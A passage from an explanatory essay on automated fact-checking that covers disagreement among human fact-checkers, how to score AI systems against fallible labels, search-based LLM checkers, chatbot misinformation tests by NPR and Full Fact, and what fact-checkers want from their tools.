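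A displayed note does not always mean that a post is false either. In 57.3% of the 171 notes displayed on posts that Grok had judged true, the writers called the central claim false, contradicting Grok's verdict. In another 37.4%, they accepted the central claim or left it alone and objected to something else, such as the framing or a minor detail. One writer began by granting that "the core story is true". A language model sorted these notes without a human check, so the percentages are approximate, but a dataset that labelled every post with a displayed note "false" would clearly mislabel some accurate posts.

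### Whether fact-checkers agree

The dependence on human labels is more of a problem if fact-checkers' verdicts aren't objective, and the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013) that they aren't. They wrote that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions about events that haven't happened yet. They attributed these habits to a naive belief that political facts are never open to interpretation, so that a politician who sees them differently must be lying.

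Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, replied to Uscinski and Butler in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015). She objected that they had generalised from anecdotes and had taken examples from outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently. Her reply included a study that found high consistency among fact-checkers.

If separate fact-checking organisations keep reaching the same verdict, the verdicts are not arbitrary, which answers one part of the criticism. But organisations that overlook the same things would also agree, and agreement on verdicts doesn't show whether they chose a fair selection of claims to check.

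Later measurements partly support both sides. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found 749 claims that both PolitiFact and the American site Snopes had checked. After adjustment for minor differences between the rating scales, the two sites' verdicts conflicted on only one claim. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, however, cite a comparison in which two American organisations rarely checked the same statements and agreed little about claims in the range of "mostly true" and "mostly false".

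These findings are compatible because fact-checkers usually agree about blatant falsehoods, which make up much of what they publish, and disagree more about the middle of the scale. Adjusting for small differences in rating removes much of the disagreement about the middle. This is sensible for testing whether fact-checkers contradict each other, but it can't show whether their finer distinctions are reliable.

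Even when a verdict has already been written, people find it harder to classify if it isn't clearly true or false. For *Fact-check?*, two people read 100 of Grok's replies and recorded whether Grok had called the post true, called it false, given a mixed answer or declined. They agreed on 84 of the 100 replies, and on 71 of the 72 that both coded as either true or false.

In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with fact-checking experience to judge claims from AI systems' answers to political questions. The specialists could search for evidence, and were told to answer "false" only when the evidence clearly contradicted the claim and "true" otherwise, even in ambiguous cases. On a test set of about 300 claims, their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts in the same project agreed more about whether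 an answer was politically neutral (0.72) than about whether a claim was true.

The low figure partly reflects how alpha works:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

About a fifth of the claims in the test set were unsupported. If the specialists answered "false" about that often, two of them answering at random would disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of claims. An alpha of 0.39 then means that the specialists disagreed on about 20%.

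Most of this disagreement was about how strictly to judge claims. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say that the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two specialists could read the same speeches and disagree about whether "most" is accurate. Stricter instructions could reduce that kind of disagreement, but somebody would have to choose the standard.

Looking for evidence can also produce disagreement. When Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators 50 claims together with the passages behind the original judgements, both annotators' labels matched the original on 94% of the claims. This was easier than finding the evidence themselves, and the passages chosen may have influenced their labels, so the result doesn't show that independent checkers would agree as often.

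### Scoring a machine against fallible people

If people disagree, a machine's score against their labels cannot simply be its accuracy. Suppose two fact-checkers each judge the same yes-or-no claims. They are equally reliable, they make their mistakes independently, and each is right with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Solving this for *p* gives:

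*p* = ½ (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))

If the two fact-checkers agree on 80% of claims, *p* is about 0.89. A machine that was right about every claim would then match either fact-checker only 89% of the time, so a researcher who used one fact-checker's verdicts as ground truth would report an error rate of 11% for the machine.

| Agreement between two fact-checkers | Each is right | Apparent error rate of a perfect machine |
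|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% |
| 80% | 89% | 11% |
| 70% | 82% | 18% |
| 60% | 72% | 28% |

When fact-checkers disagree with each other, a machine's failure to match their verdicts is weaker evidence that it is worse than people. If two fact-checkers agree 80% of the time, a machine exactly as good as they are, with independent errors, would match either of them only 80% of the time.

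High scores can mislead for the same reason. A machine that reproduced one fact-checker's verdicts exactly, mistakes included, would be right 89% of the time but score 100% against that person, higher than a machine that was always right. A news classifier trained and tested on one organisation's verdicts may partly do the same, because learning the organisation's consistent mistakes raises its score.

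A human fact-checker who is right 89% of the time is still wrong about one claim in nine, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer that person's verdict to a machine's when they differ. Using more fact-checkers would help. If three with that accuracy vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time.

However, independence is a strong assumption. Two fact-checkers who trust the same faulty press release will agree and both be wrong, so the table can overstate people's reliability. The equation also has a second solution, in which each fact-checker is right only 11% of the time. We can't rule this out from agreement alone, but we reject it because we have other reasons to think that professionals are usually right.

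Two AI models can also make the same mistakes. *Fact-check?* compared Grok's verdicts with those of a model from the AI search company Perplexity, which agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, excluding posts that the Perplexity model could not resolve or called mixed. According to the paper, these rates overstate accuracy wherever both models err in the same direction.

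Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected fact-checking requests that X users had sent to the Grok and Perplexity bots in 2025, and had professional fact-checkers rate a sample of the posts. In the February 2026 version of the study, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other significantly more often, 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through its developer interface did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers.

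By September, Renault and colleagues had expanded the sample to 188 posts, each rated by three fact-checkers. *Fact-check?* reports that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, so the earlier gap had almost disappeared.

The fact-checkers could rate a post false, uncertain or true. Random guessing among three equally common labels would produce only 33% agreement, so 59.3% is a better result than it would be on a yes-or-no scale. If we adapt the earlier calculation by assuming that mistakes fall equally often on the two wrong labels, each fact-checker would be right about 75% of the time and Grok about 73%. A perfect machine would then match a fact-checker on only 75% of posts. Real fact-checkers don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the estimates show why 57.9% should not be read as Grok's accuracy.

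Overall agreement also doesn't show that Grok was as good as a professional, because it treats all disagreements alike. Two fact-checkers may mostly differ over whether a post is false or merely uncertain, while a machine with the same agreement rate may label some false posts true. Labeling a false post true is worse for a reader who wants to know whether to believe it.

Wilde and colleagues built an AI judge that could search the web, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.69 against the specialists' final labels. In most of the disagreements, the AI judge called a claim false when the specialists had called it true. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these cases and found that in 60% the AI judge had either been right or identified a real ambiguity. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

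That result favours the machine, but less than it first appears. The instructions were to mark ambiguous claims true, so the AI judge broke them whenever it marked one false, even if there were reasonable grounds for doing so. The review also concentrated on cases where the machine was stricter than the specialists. Specialists and machines may also have made the same mistakes, which a review of disagreements would not find.

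### The BMJ and Facebook

All of this assumes that each claim has a correct label, even if people or machines may fail to identify it. A dispute in 2021 shows how that assumption can fail. That November, the BMJ, a British medical journal, published an investigation into Ventavia, a contractor that ran some sites in the main trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. A former regional director at Ventavia alleged that the contractor had falsified data and been slow to follow up reports of side effects.

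Lead Stories, a fact-checking partner of Facebook, reviewed the article and wrote in its headline that the journal had not revealed "disqualifying" flaws in the trial. Facebook then attached a warning to posts that shared the article. In an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg that December, The BMJ's editors called the fact-check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible" and complained that it had not identified any factual errors. Lead Stories refused to change it.

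The label also became harsher as Facebook applied it. According to the open letter, some users saw a warning that the article was missing context. Facebook told others who tried to post it that people who repeatedly shared "false information" might have their posts moved lower in the news feed. It told group administrators that the posts were "partly false".

The journal and the fact-checker were largely arguing about different things. The BMJ defended the accuracy of its reporting on one contractor, while Lead Stories was concerned about what readers might conclude about the whole trial and, by extension, the vaccine. Both could have accepted every sentence in the article and still disagreed about whether the risk of some readers concluding too much justified a warning label. More evidence from the trial sites would not have settled that disagreement.

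A researcher who wanted to use the case as training data would have to decide how to label it. Facebook's warning used the phrase "Missing Context" and added that the information could mislead people. *A misinformation playbook* puts "Missing Context" in its "Not Clear" category and "Misleading" in "False".

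## Checking a claim against evidence with language models and web search

Evidence-based checkers avoid many of the problems with labels, but they need documents, which language models can now find and read. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Pikuliak, 2024) reviewed 199 papers and found that researchers use these models to verify claims, generate new data and evaluate other systems.

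### From a post to a verdict

In June 2026, Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a historic monastery in Ukraine's capital, and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Suppose somebody posted: "Disgusting. Ukraine has bombed its own World Heritage monastery." An evidence-based checker might handle this post as follows.

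The checker starts by splitting the post into claims. It sets aside "disgusting" because that is an opinion. The remaining claims are that the monastery is a World Heritage Site, that something hit it, and that Ukraine was responsible. Only the accusation against Ukraine is false, and a single verdict on the whole post would hide that.

The language model then writes search queries, and their wording affects which pages it finds. A search for "why Ukraine bombed monastery" is more likely to turn up pages that accept the accusation than a search for "Kyiv monastery damage June 2026".

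The search engine returns titles, addresses and short extracts, and the model chooses which pages to open. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) tested models this way in *LIVENEWSBENCH*, using questions about recent news. Each search returned ten results, and a model could make up to five searches and open up to five pages before answering. The checker also has to discard pages that don't help, such as a visitor's guide to the monastery or a report on a different attack. Some checkers drop sources their designers don't trust.

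The model classifies each remaining page as supporting the accusation, refuting it or doing neither. This is close to the stance-detection task on which the Fake News Challenge programs did badly. An article reporting that Russian officials blame Ukraine is evidence that they made the accusation, but a weak model may count it as evidence that the accusation is true.

Finally, the checker combines these judgements. Suppose three pages support the accusation and five refute it. A majority vote would reject it. The checker could instead accept a claim if the share of supporting pages reaches a chosen threshold. Three pages out of eight is 37.5%, so a checker with a 25% threshold would wrongly call the accusation supported, while one with a 50% threshold would not. Both methods treat each page as independent evidence, although all three supporting pages may have copied the same press release.

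Other designs let the model weigh the evidence as a whole and search again if it finds too little. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system that plans its queries, retrieves and summarises pages, combines the evidence, searches again if necessary and then gives a verdict. Although it uses a small language model with 4 billion parameters, it reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with professional verdicts, and beat earlier systems built on much larger models.

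On the recent-news questions, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the model, the search procedure and the number of searches allowed. A claim that language models with search can or cannot check facts therefore means little unless it specifies the system.

### Claims less than a day old

Most tests use claims that fact-checkers settled long ago. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, a system for new claims. It searches for related news and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Its two outcomes are "supported" and "not supported", so a claim that reporters have disproved can get the same result as one that nobody has written about.

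RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing benchmarks, better than comparable earlier systems. Arya and colleagues also tested limits on the documents it could use as evidence. Allowing only relevant documents improved macro-F1 by 14.7%, compared with 5.9% for allowing only mainstream news. Applying both limits improved it by 19.1%.

They then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims, each published within the previous 24 hours. For the comparison, the fact-checkers and the system both had only the evidence available at the time.

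In this study's scores, "supported" is the positive label. With an evidence threshold of 75%, RealTiCheck had a precision of 0.88, meaning that fact-checkers gave the same label to 88% of the claims it labeled "supported". With a threshold of 25%, its F1 was 0.83.

With a higher threshold for "supported", the system accepts fewer false claims but also rejects more true ones because early coverage is thin or contradictory. A platform that put warnings on everything "not supported" would then catch more falsehoods but also mislabel more accurate posts. Arya and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold to the situation, for example to avoid false positives in routine use or to maximise recall during high-stakes events. Their positive label is "supported", so a false positive is an unsupported claim that the system accepts.

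An F1 of 0.83 is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the claims were really supported. If 70% were, a program that called every claim supported would have a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. If only half were, the same program would have an F1 of 0.67, and 0.83 would be a much better result.

On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, RealTiCheck's F1 was 0.87. Those claims were probably easier to check and more reliably labeled. Professional fact-checkers often disagree about new posts, as they did about those Renault and colleagues collected on X, so some of RealTiCheck's apparent errors on the other claims may have been defensible.

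Despite these reservations, the study addresses Xiao and Mayer's complaint that researchers seldom test their systems in real time. RealTiCheck was tested in real time against professionals and remained useful.

### Web search and ready-made fact-checks

A checker can only be as good as the documents it finds. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how much better models predict PolitiFact's ratings when someone has chosen the documents for them. This is the test of 15 models mentioned earlier.

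The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The main comparison used 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. For each claim, the model chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answered "not enough information". In one condition, it received only the claim and who had made it, although models with built-in web search could search the web. In the other, it also received summaries of PolitiFact articles. A program selected the summaries, usually six per claim, by comparing the claim with a database of 24,451 summaries.

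Without search or summaries, no model did well. Macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.14 for the smallest Llama 3.2 model to 0.38 for OpenAI's o1. The table shows the models that were available both with and without search.

| Model | Claim only | Web search | Summaries | Web search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
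| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The summaries raised macro-F1 by an average of 233% across all models and settings. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is access to the right information rather than their ability to reason about it.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion very well, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. In 98% of cases, the six summaries given to the model included the one for the claim being tested. A model could therefore score highly by finding that summary and copying the rating, without weighing any evidence. Scores of about 0.9 show that language models can reuse a professional's verdict. Researchers would have to rerun the test without the ratings to find out whether models can reach the same verdict from the professional's evidence. Even with the ratings included, the smallest Llama model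 reached only 0.38 with six summaries.

Web search often led to PolitiFact as well. The search version of GPT-4o linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers and scored 0.76, while the search version of GPT-4o mini linked to it in 44% and scored 0.57. Since they cited it about equally often, the gap probably comes mostly from how well they used what they found. GPT-4o mini also did worse with search and summaries together than with summaries alone. The search version is a separate model, so search isn't the only difference between the two setups, but the extra web pages may have led it away from an answer it already had.

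The Gemini results are weak evidence about the value of search, because the search feature apparently contributed very little. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a web address in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and Flash Thinking included none.

The scoring was also strict, because a model that rated a Pants on Fire claim False got no more credit than one that rated it True. For many readers, confusing False with Pants on Fire would hardly matter. With search and summaries, GPT-4o found 98% of the False claims but only 64% of the Pants on Fire ones.

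All 15 models, including GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0, Llama 3.2, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1, date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models have superseded them, so the low scores no longer describe what the best systems can do. The test also left out breaking news, since PolitiFact had already published an article about every claim.

### Two tests of chatbots in 2026

Two tests published in 2026 seem to conflict on whether people can rely on chatbots to check facts. NPR, the American public broadcaster, found that chatbots handled foreign propaganda better than search engines did. Full Fact recorded dozens of major errors and concluded that chatbots are not a foolproof way to check claims.

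For NPR's test, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, supplied 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each: a neutral one, like "Did this happen?", and one that assumed the falsehood was true, like "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" In mid-July they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to four search engines.

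In the test reported in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the chatbots clearly debunked the falsehood about three quarters of the time. They did not challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. The search engines failed on 18 of 120 result pages, or 15%, even though NPR judged them leniently. A page failed only if all its relevant results repeated the falsehood, so one corrective link was enough to pass.

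The remaining chatbot answers, roughly a fifth, were muddled. For example, Meta AI said the magazine Le Point had reported that Ukrainian soldiers were staying illegally in France. Le Point had never published the story, which came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

The summaries that search engines now put above their links did worse than the chatbots or the links, though Google's debunked most of the falsehoods. Bing's appeared for fewer than half the questions and failed on most of those. A Google spokesperson objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links.

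Full Fact began its test in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to three Gemini models, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5, and they asked again after publication. In the first five months they found 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all identified a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real, and Grok identified a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

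The tests differ first in timing. By mid-July, NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every narrative in NPR's test, and many of the narratives had been circulating for weeks or months. Full Fact began asking its questions before it published its own article, when there was often less for a chatbot to find. Of the 39 errors the chatbots made in Full Fact's test, 33 came before publication and six after. Five of those six repeated an earlier mistake. In the sixth, Grok corrected a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

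Full Fact's articles probably explain part of the improvement, since some chatbots cited them in their corrected answers. But other outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime, and a chatbot can change its answer between attempts without any new evidence.

Full Fact also asked mostly about images and videos, which were the subject of 27 of the 33 errors before publication. The pipeline described above works poorly for these, because a text search can find reports of a fire in Tel Aviv without showing whether a particular video was filmed there. Many of NPR's questions, however, could be answered from written reports alone.

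OpenAI pointed out that the questions in Full Fact's chatbot test contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files. A model that cannot open the link has to guess from the wording of the question. The test is still informative because a real user might paste the same link, but it doesn't measure how well the models analyse images.

Full Fact accessed the models through developer interfaces, which can behave differently from the public apps, and two of its three Gemini models were from an older generation. Google said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, the chatbot "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran this retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the results, when Gemini could probably find the published fact-checks.

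The figures are not comparable either. NPR reported a rate, whereas Full Fact listed 39 errors without saying how many questions it had asked. That many errors would be alarming in 100 answers, but in 2,000 it would be better than NPR's result. Every narrative in NPR's test was false, so a chatbot that disputed everything would have got a perfect score. Full Fact's list includes mistakes that NPR's test could not have detected, such as a Gemini model calling genuine footage of a market fire AI-generated.

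Together, the results suggest that a chatbot with web search is a reasonable first check on a written rumour that reporters have had time to investigate. They give much less reason to trust a chatbot's answer about a new photograph.

### New claims that old facts can answer

If an evidence-based checker judges a claim correctly, it may have found good evidence, or its language model may have learned the answer in training. The second possibility, called contamination, makes test scores a poor guide to how well the system will check news in practice. Xu and colleagues tried to avoid this by building their test from new events each month.

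He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* that a model can sometimes judge a recent claim using older facts. They collected 901 claims that fact-checkers had published between October and December 2025, after the known training cut-offs of the models they tested. One claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model could reject it by knowing that Trump was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30.

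To find such cases, He and colleagues asked each model to write a fact-check of the claim from memory. Another model extracted the pieces of evidence from that article and from the professional one. A program then paired similar pieces, using each piece only once, and chose the pairs that gave the highest total similarity:

contamination score = total similarity of the best pairs / number of pieces in the professional fact-check

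If the professional article relied on Trump's birth date and the age requirement, and the model's article matched them with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, the score would be 1.7 / 2 = 0.85. If the model's article matched only the birth date, the score would be 0.45. The researchers calculated the score with three measures of similarity, and counted a claim as contaminated for a model only if the score passed the threshold on all three. The thresholds were 0.6 for two measures that compare meaning and 0.25 for a stricter one that compares words.

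By this standard, the share of new claims that were contaminated ranged from 17% for GPT-5.2 to 29% for Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5's developers have not disclosed its training cut-off, so its training data may include some of the late-2025 news.

He and colleagues then had each model check the claims using web and image search. The last column of the table covers 154 claims that none of the three measures flagged for any of the six models. All figures are macro-F1 scores.

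| Model | Contaminated claims | Other claims | 154 strictly filtered claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Every model did better on the contaminated claims than on the others, although the differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were not statistically significant. Background knowledge also seems to help with searching. Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro changed the direction of their searches more often on claims they could not answer from memory, presumably because they had less knowledge to guide them.

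On the strictly filtered claims, every model had a macro-F1 below 0.56, and the highest accuracy was 63.6%. Fact-checkers had refuted 105 of the 154 claims, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have been 68.2% accurate. But its macro-F1 would have been about 0.27, because it would have missed every supported claim and every claim without enough evidence. Only 19 of the claims were supported, so a few answers could noticeably change a model's macro-F1.

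These scores are a reason for caution about the higher ones on older benchmarks. The newest claim in the part of AVeriTeC that He and colleagues examined dates from October 2020, and the models could reproduce much more of the evidence for those claims from memory. Memorized evidence may also explain some of ClaimCheck's 76.4%.

Contamination is mainly a problem for measurement, though. Human fact-checkers can use what they already know, such as the minimum age for senators, and a model that rejects the Barron Trump rumour from background knowledge is also working properly. Plenty of real misinformation recycles old material, so estimates of everyday performance should include contaminated claims. But researchers need to report the results for those claims separately if they want to know how well models check claims about new events.

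### Thin, outdated and misleading evidence

Some claims have little reliable coverage. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers tested models on false narratives of this kind. According to Abu-Fadel, the models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. Fact-checkers' articles may not explain the whole difference, because fact-checkers may choose falsehoods that are easier to disprove.

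A checker should decline to give a verdict when evidence is missing, but the models in the PolitiFact test were bad at recognising such cases. DeVerna and colleagues treated a model as having enough information if the program had retrieved the matching summary. The models gave a verdict on about 90% of claims whether or not the program had retrieved that summary, and when they answered "not enough information", they were often wrong.

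Other claims have plenty of coverage, but some of it is out of date. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied 144 questions whose answers change over time. Web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 49% to 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34% to 65%. Many of the questions were hard by design, so these figures don't represent ordinary use.

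Hu and colleagues investigated why the two models failed. They checked whether each model had retrieved the necessary documents, and ran it again with only those documents. If the model now answered correctly but went wrong again when they put the other search results back, those results had distracted it. Distraction was the biggest cause of failure, with the models often having the right evidence but choosing something else.

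This seems to contradict DeVerna and colleagues, who blamed a lack of access to the right information. But their summaries included a verdict and usually faced little competing information, whereas real search results often conflict. Better search would help much more with missing evidence than with conflicting evidence.

In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues chose which documents GPT-5.4-mini saw. The model answered 71% of the questions correctly when it saw only the right documents. Accuracy fell to 65% when they added outdated pages, and to 56% when they added a mixture of outdated pages and pages about slightly different questions. For a question about the most Album of the Year wins, for example, one misleading page gave the record among artists only. When the researchers also added old stories with new dates and pages with invented facts, accuracy fell to 43%, or 34% when they hid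 the web addresses.

Asking GPT-5.4-mini to assess each document before answering raised its accuracy from 43% to 58% when the addresses were visible, but the same request reduced the accuracy of a weaker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 35% to 20%. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer.

The models relied heavily on where a document seemed to come from. Accuracy fell by 24 percentage points when Hu and colleagues swapped the web addresses of true and false documents without changing the text. It is sensible to judge a report partly by its publisher, as people do, but a convincing imitation of a trusted outlet, like the fake Le Point video, can then mislead a checker that would have rejected the same story from an unknown site.

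Propagandists can also publish so much that their material crowds out better sources. NPR found that Claude's answers contained more links to state-aligned sites when it failed to debunk a falsehood than when it succeeded. The language of the question may also affect the answer. NPR cites a study in Nature in which models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, which the researchers attributed to the government's control of the media. A checker could follow every step of the pipeline correctly and still repeat whatever dominates the pages available in the language of the question.

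Links to sources help users catch such mistakes only if the sources support the answer. In another study that NPR cites, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated.

NewsGuard's earlier audits show what can happen when companies give chatbots web search and no longer let them decline to answer. In August 2024, leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time and refused to answer 31% of the time, according to The Decoder. A year later, they repeated false claims 35% of the time and never refused. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes both the new errors and some improvements to web access and to the companies' decision to let the chatbots answer more questions.

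If the remaining answers were all debunks, the share of debunks rose from 51% to 65%, so users got more correct answers as well as more false ones. The extra answers explain only part of the increase in errors, because the share with false information also rose among the questions the chatbots answered, from 26% to 35%. The later NPR test used different questions, so the two sets of figures don't form a trend. A count of correct answers also doesn't capture the difference between no answer and a false one. Someone who gets no answer may look elsewhere, while someone who gets a confident false answer has less reason to.

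## What journalists and scientists contribute

Web search only gives a language model access to what somebody has already published. The argument that automated checking depends on people starts from this fact:

1. A verdict needs evidence.
2. For new events, the evidence is often not online yet.
3. People produce it by witnessing events, interviewing those involved, obtaining records and running studies.
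4. A checker that only searches therefore relies on those people.

### Testing the argument

A verdict needs evidence, but existing evidence can be enough. Nobody had to do any new reporting to reject the rumour about Barron Trump's Senate run. Sometimes a picture itself contains evidence that it is fake, such as garbled lettering on a sign.

Only some claims can be checked against evidence that is already online. Arya and colleagues call the evidence on recent claims "sparse and evolving", but many new claims are about old material. Of the 33 chatbot errors that Full Fact recorded before publishing its own articles, at least a dozen concerned genuine footage, or clips from games and television, passed off as something else. One video, supposedly of an Iranian attack on Tel Aviv, showed a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia. Another, supposedly of an Israeli soldier knocked down by a blast, came from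 an Egyptian television series. Debunking these clips didn't require anyone to witness anything new, but somebody had to connect each one with its origin.

The questions Full Fact put to chatbots before and after publishing its articles are also a useful test of whether chatbots depend on fact-checkers. Grok at first called an AI-generated picture of burning Jewish charity ambulances real. After Full Fact published its article, Grok debunked the picture and cited the article, so in this case it clearly relied on a person's work. Grok and one Gemini model also used a Full Fact article to correct themselves about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models still called the image real after publication. The trial can't show that the chatbots needed a fact-checker, because a more thorough search might have found the same evidence.

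The people who produce evidence are often not journalists. Officials compile statistics, courts keep records, and bystanders film what they see. Instruments can record an earthquake without a witness, although people install them and publish the readings. The argument therefore better supports the claim that automated checkers depend on people in general than the claim that they depend on professional fact-checkers. It also applies only to checkers that search for existing evidence. An agent that could write to a ministry and ask for its figures would be gathering new evidence.

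### What fact-checkers want from a tool

In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professionals in June and July 2024 about how they reach verdicts and what they need from software. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations, and two were freelance investigative journalists who had previously worked for one. The ten came from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas and had two to twelve years' experience.

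These interviewees saw finding evidence as the core of their job and wanted primary sources, such as court documents, official data, original recordings or the person who first made the claim. One journalist avoided citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation". Automated systems tend to use news articles, Wikipedia and existing fact-checks, which are easier to process. According to Warren and colleagues, these systems also judge each document by itself, whereas fact-checkers compare sources as they work.

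When no document contained the information, the interviewees asked someone. A Ukrainian journalist, for example, asked environmental experts whether a number was realistic. To help with this, software would first have to detect that something was missing, which the models in the PolitiFact test were bad at, and then identify what the fact-checker should ask for.

What the interviewees wanted explained depended on the stage of the work:

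| Stage | What tools do | What fact-checkers want explained |
|---|---|---|
| Finding claims | Monitor social media, filter and rank claims | Which keywords the tool searched for and what made a claim stand out |
| Gathering evidence | Research a subject, locate where a picture was taken, spot automated accounts | Search terms, sources checked, why each is relevant and credible |
| Reaching a verdict | Detect misinformation and AI-made media | The evidence used, the reasoning and the causes of any uncertainty |
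| Writing it up | Edit, summarise, draft | Enough detail for a reader to repeat the check |

Most interviewees cared little about how claim-finding tools worked, because a bad suggestion does little harm. They were far more demanding of tools that judge whether a claim is true. Many detection tools give a percentage, and several interviewees didn't know what to do with it. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. A Polish fact-checker said a score of 70% alone would make him more sceptical, but it would be useful if the tool added a reason, for example that scientific journals had often retracted papers by a key report's author.

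Technical transparency didn't help much either. An American journalist who trains other journalists recalled a tool that linked to a 20-page academic paper about deep learning, which she could not follow. She would rather have a plain account of the tool's steps, such as which posts it searched and which keywords it used to narrow them down.

The interviewees wanted such accounts partly so that readers could repeat their checks, and some avoided paid tools for the same reason. A Polish director said software that labelled claims true or false without explaining why "would be censorship".

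Many tools also worked poorly outside English. A Nigerian journalist said that transcription tools could not understand his accent.

Fact-checkers do not always meet this standard. Several struggled to explain how they finally decide, and one called it "instinct". Their articles also make the research look much tidier than it was. People and machines can both provide sources and steps that someone else can check, so it is reasonable to ask for those. It would be unfair to demand that a machine reveal every cause of its verdict, since people cannot do so.

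Ten interviews, all in English, cannot show how common these views are. The interviewees complained about ChatGPT inventing answers in mid-2024, before many of the search-equipped systems described above. Fact-checkers will still need checkable evidence as models improve, because they have to defend the result to readers.

### When the evidence is a scientific study

To check a scientific claim, someone has to find the relevant study and judge what it shows. On 11 March 2020, an article in *The Lancet Respiratory Medicine* theorised that drugs such as ibuprofen could worsen COVID-19. France's health minister then advised people on Twitter to avoid ibuprofen when possible. Users reposted the minister's message nearly 43,000 times, compared with 7,500 reposts of a World Health Organization message four days later that said ibuprofen was safe.

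An evidence-based checker could have found the article in a respected journal and rated the minister's advice as supported. A scientist would have noticed that the article offered a hypothesis rather than a trial result, and that the question in its title was about patients with hypertension and diabetes, not the general public. The best verdict that week may have been that nobody yet knew whether the advice was right.

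This example comes from *SciClops* (Smeros, Castillo and Aberer, 2021), which describes an early system built to help people without scientific training check such claims. A language model first picks out sentences that contain scientific claims from news articles and social media posts. The system then groups similar claims with research papers, using their wording and the links from articles to papers. Finally, it ranks the claims and shows the user related papers, news stories and any earlier fact-checks.

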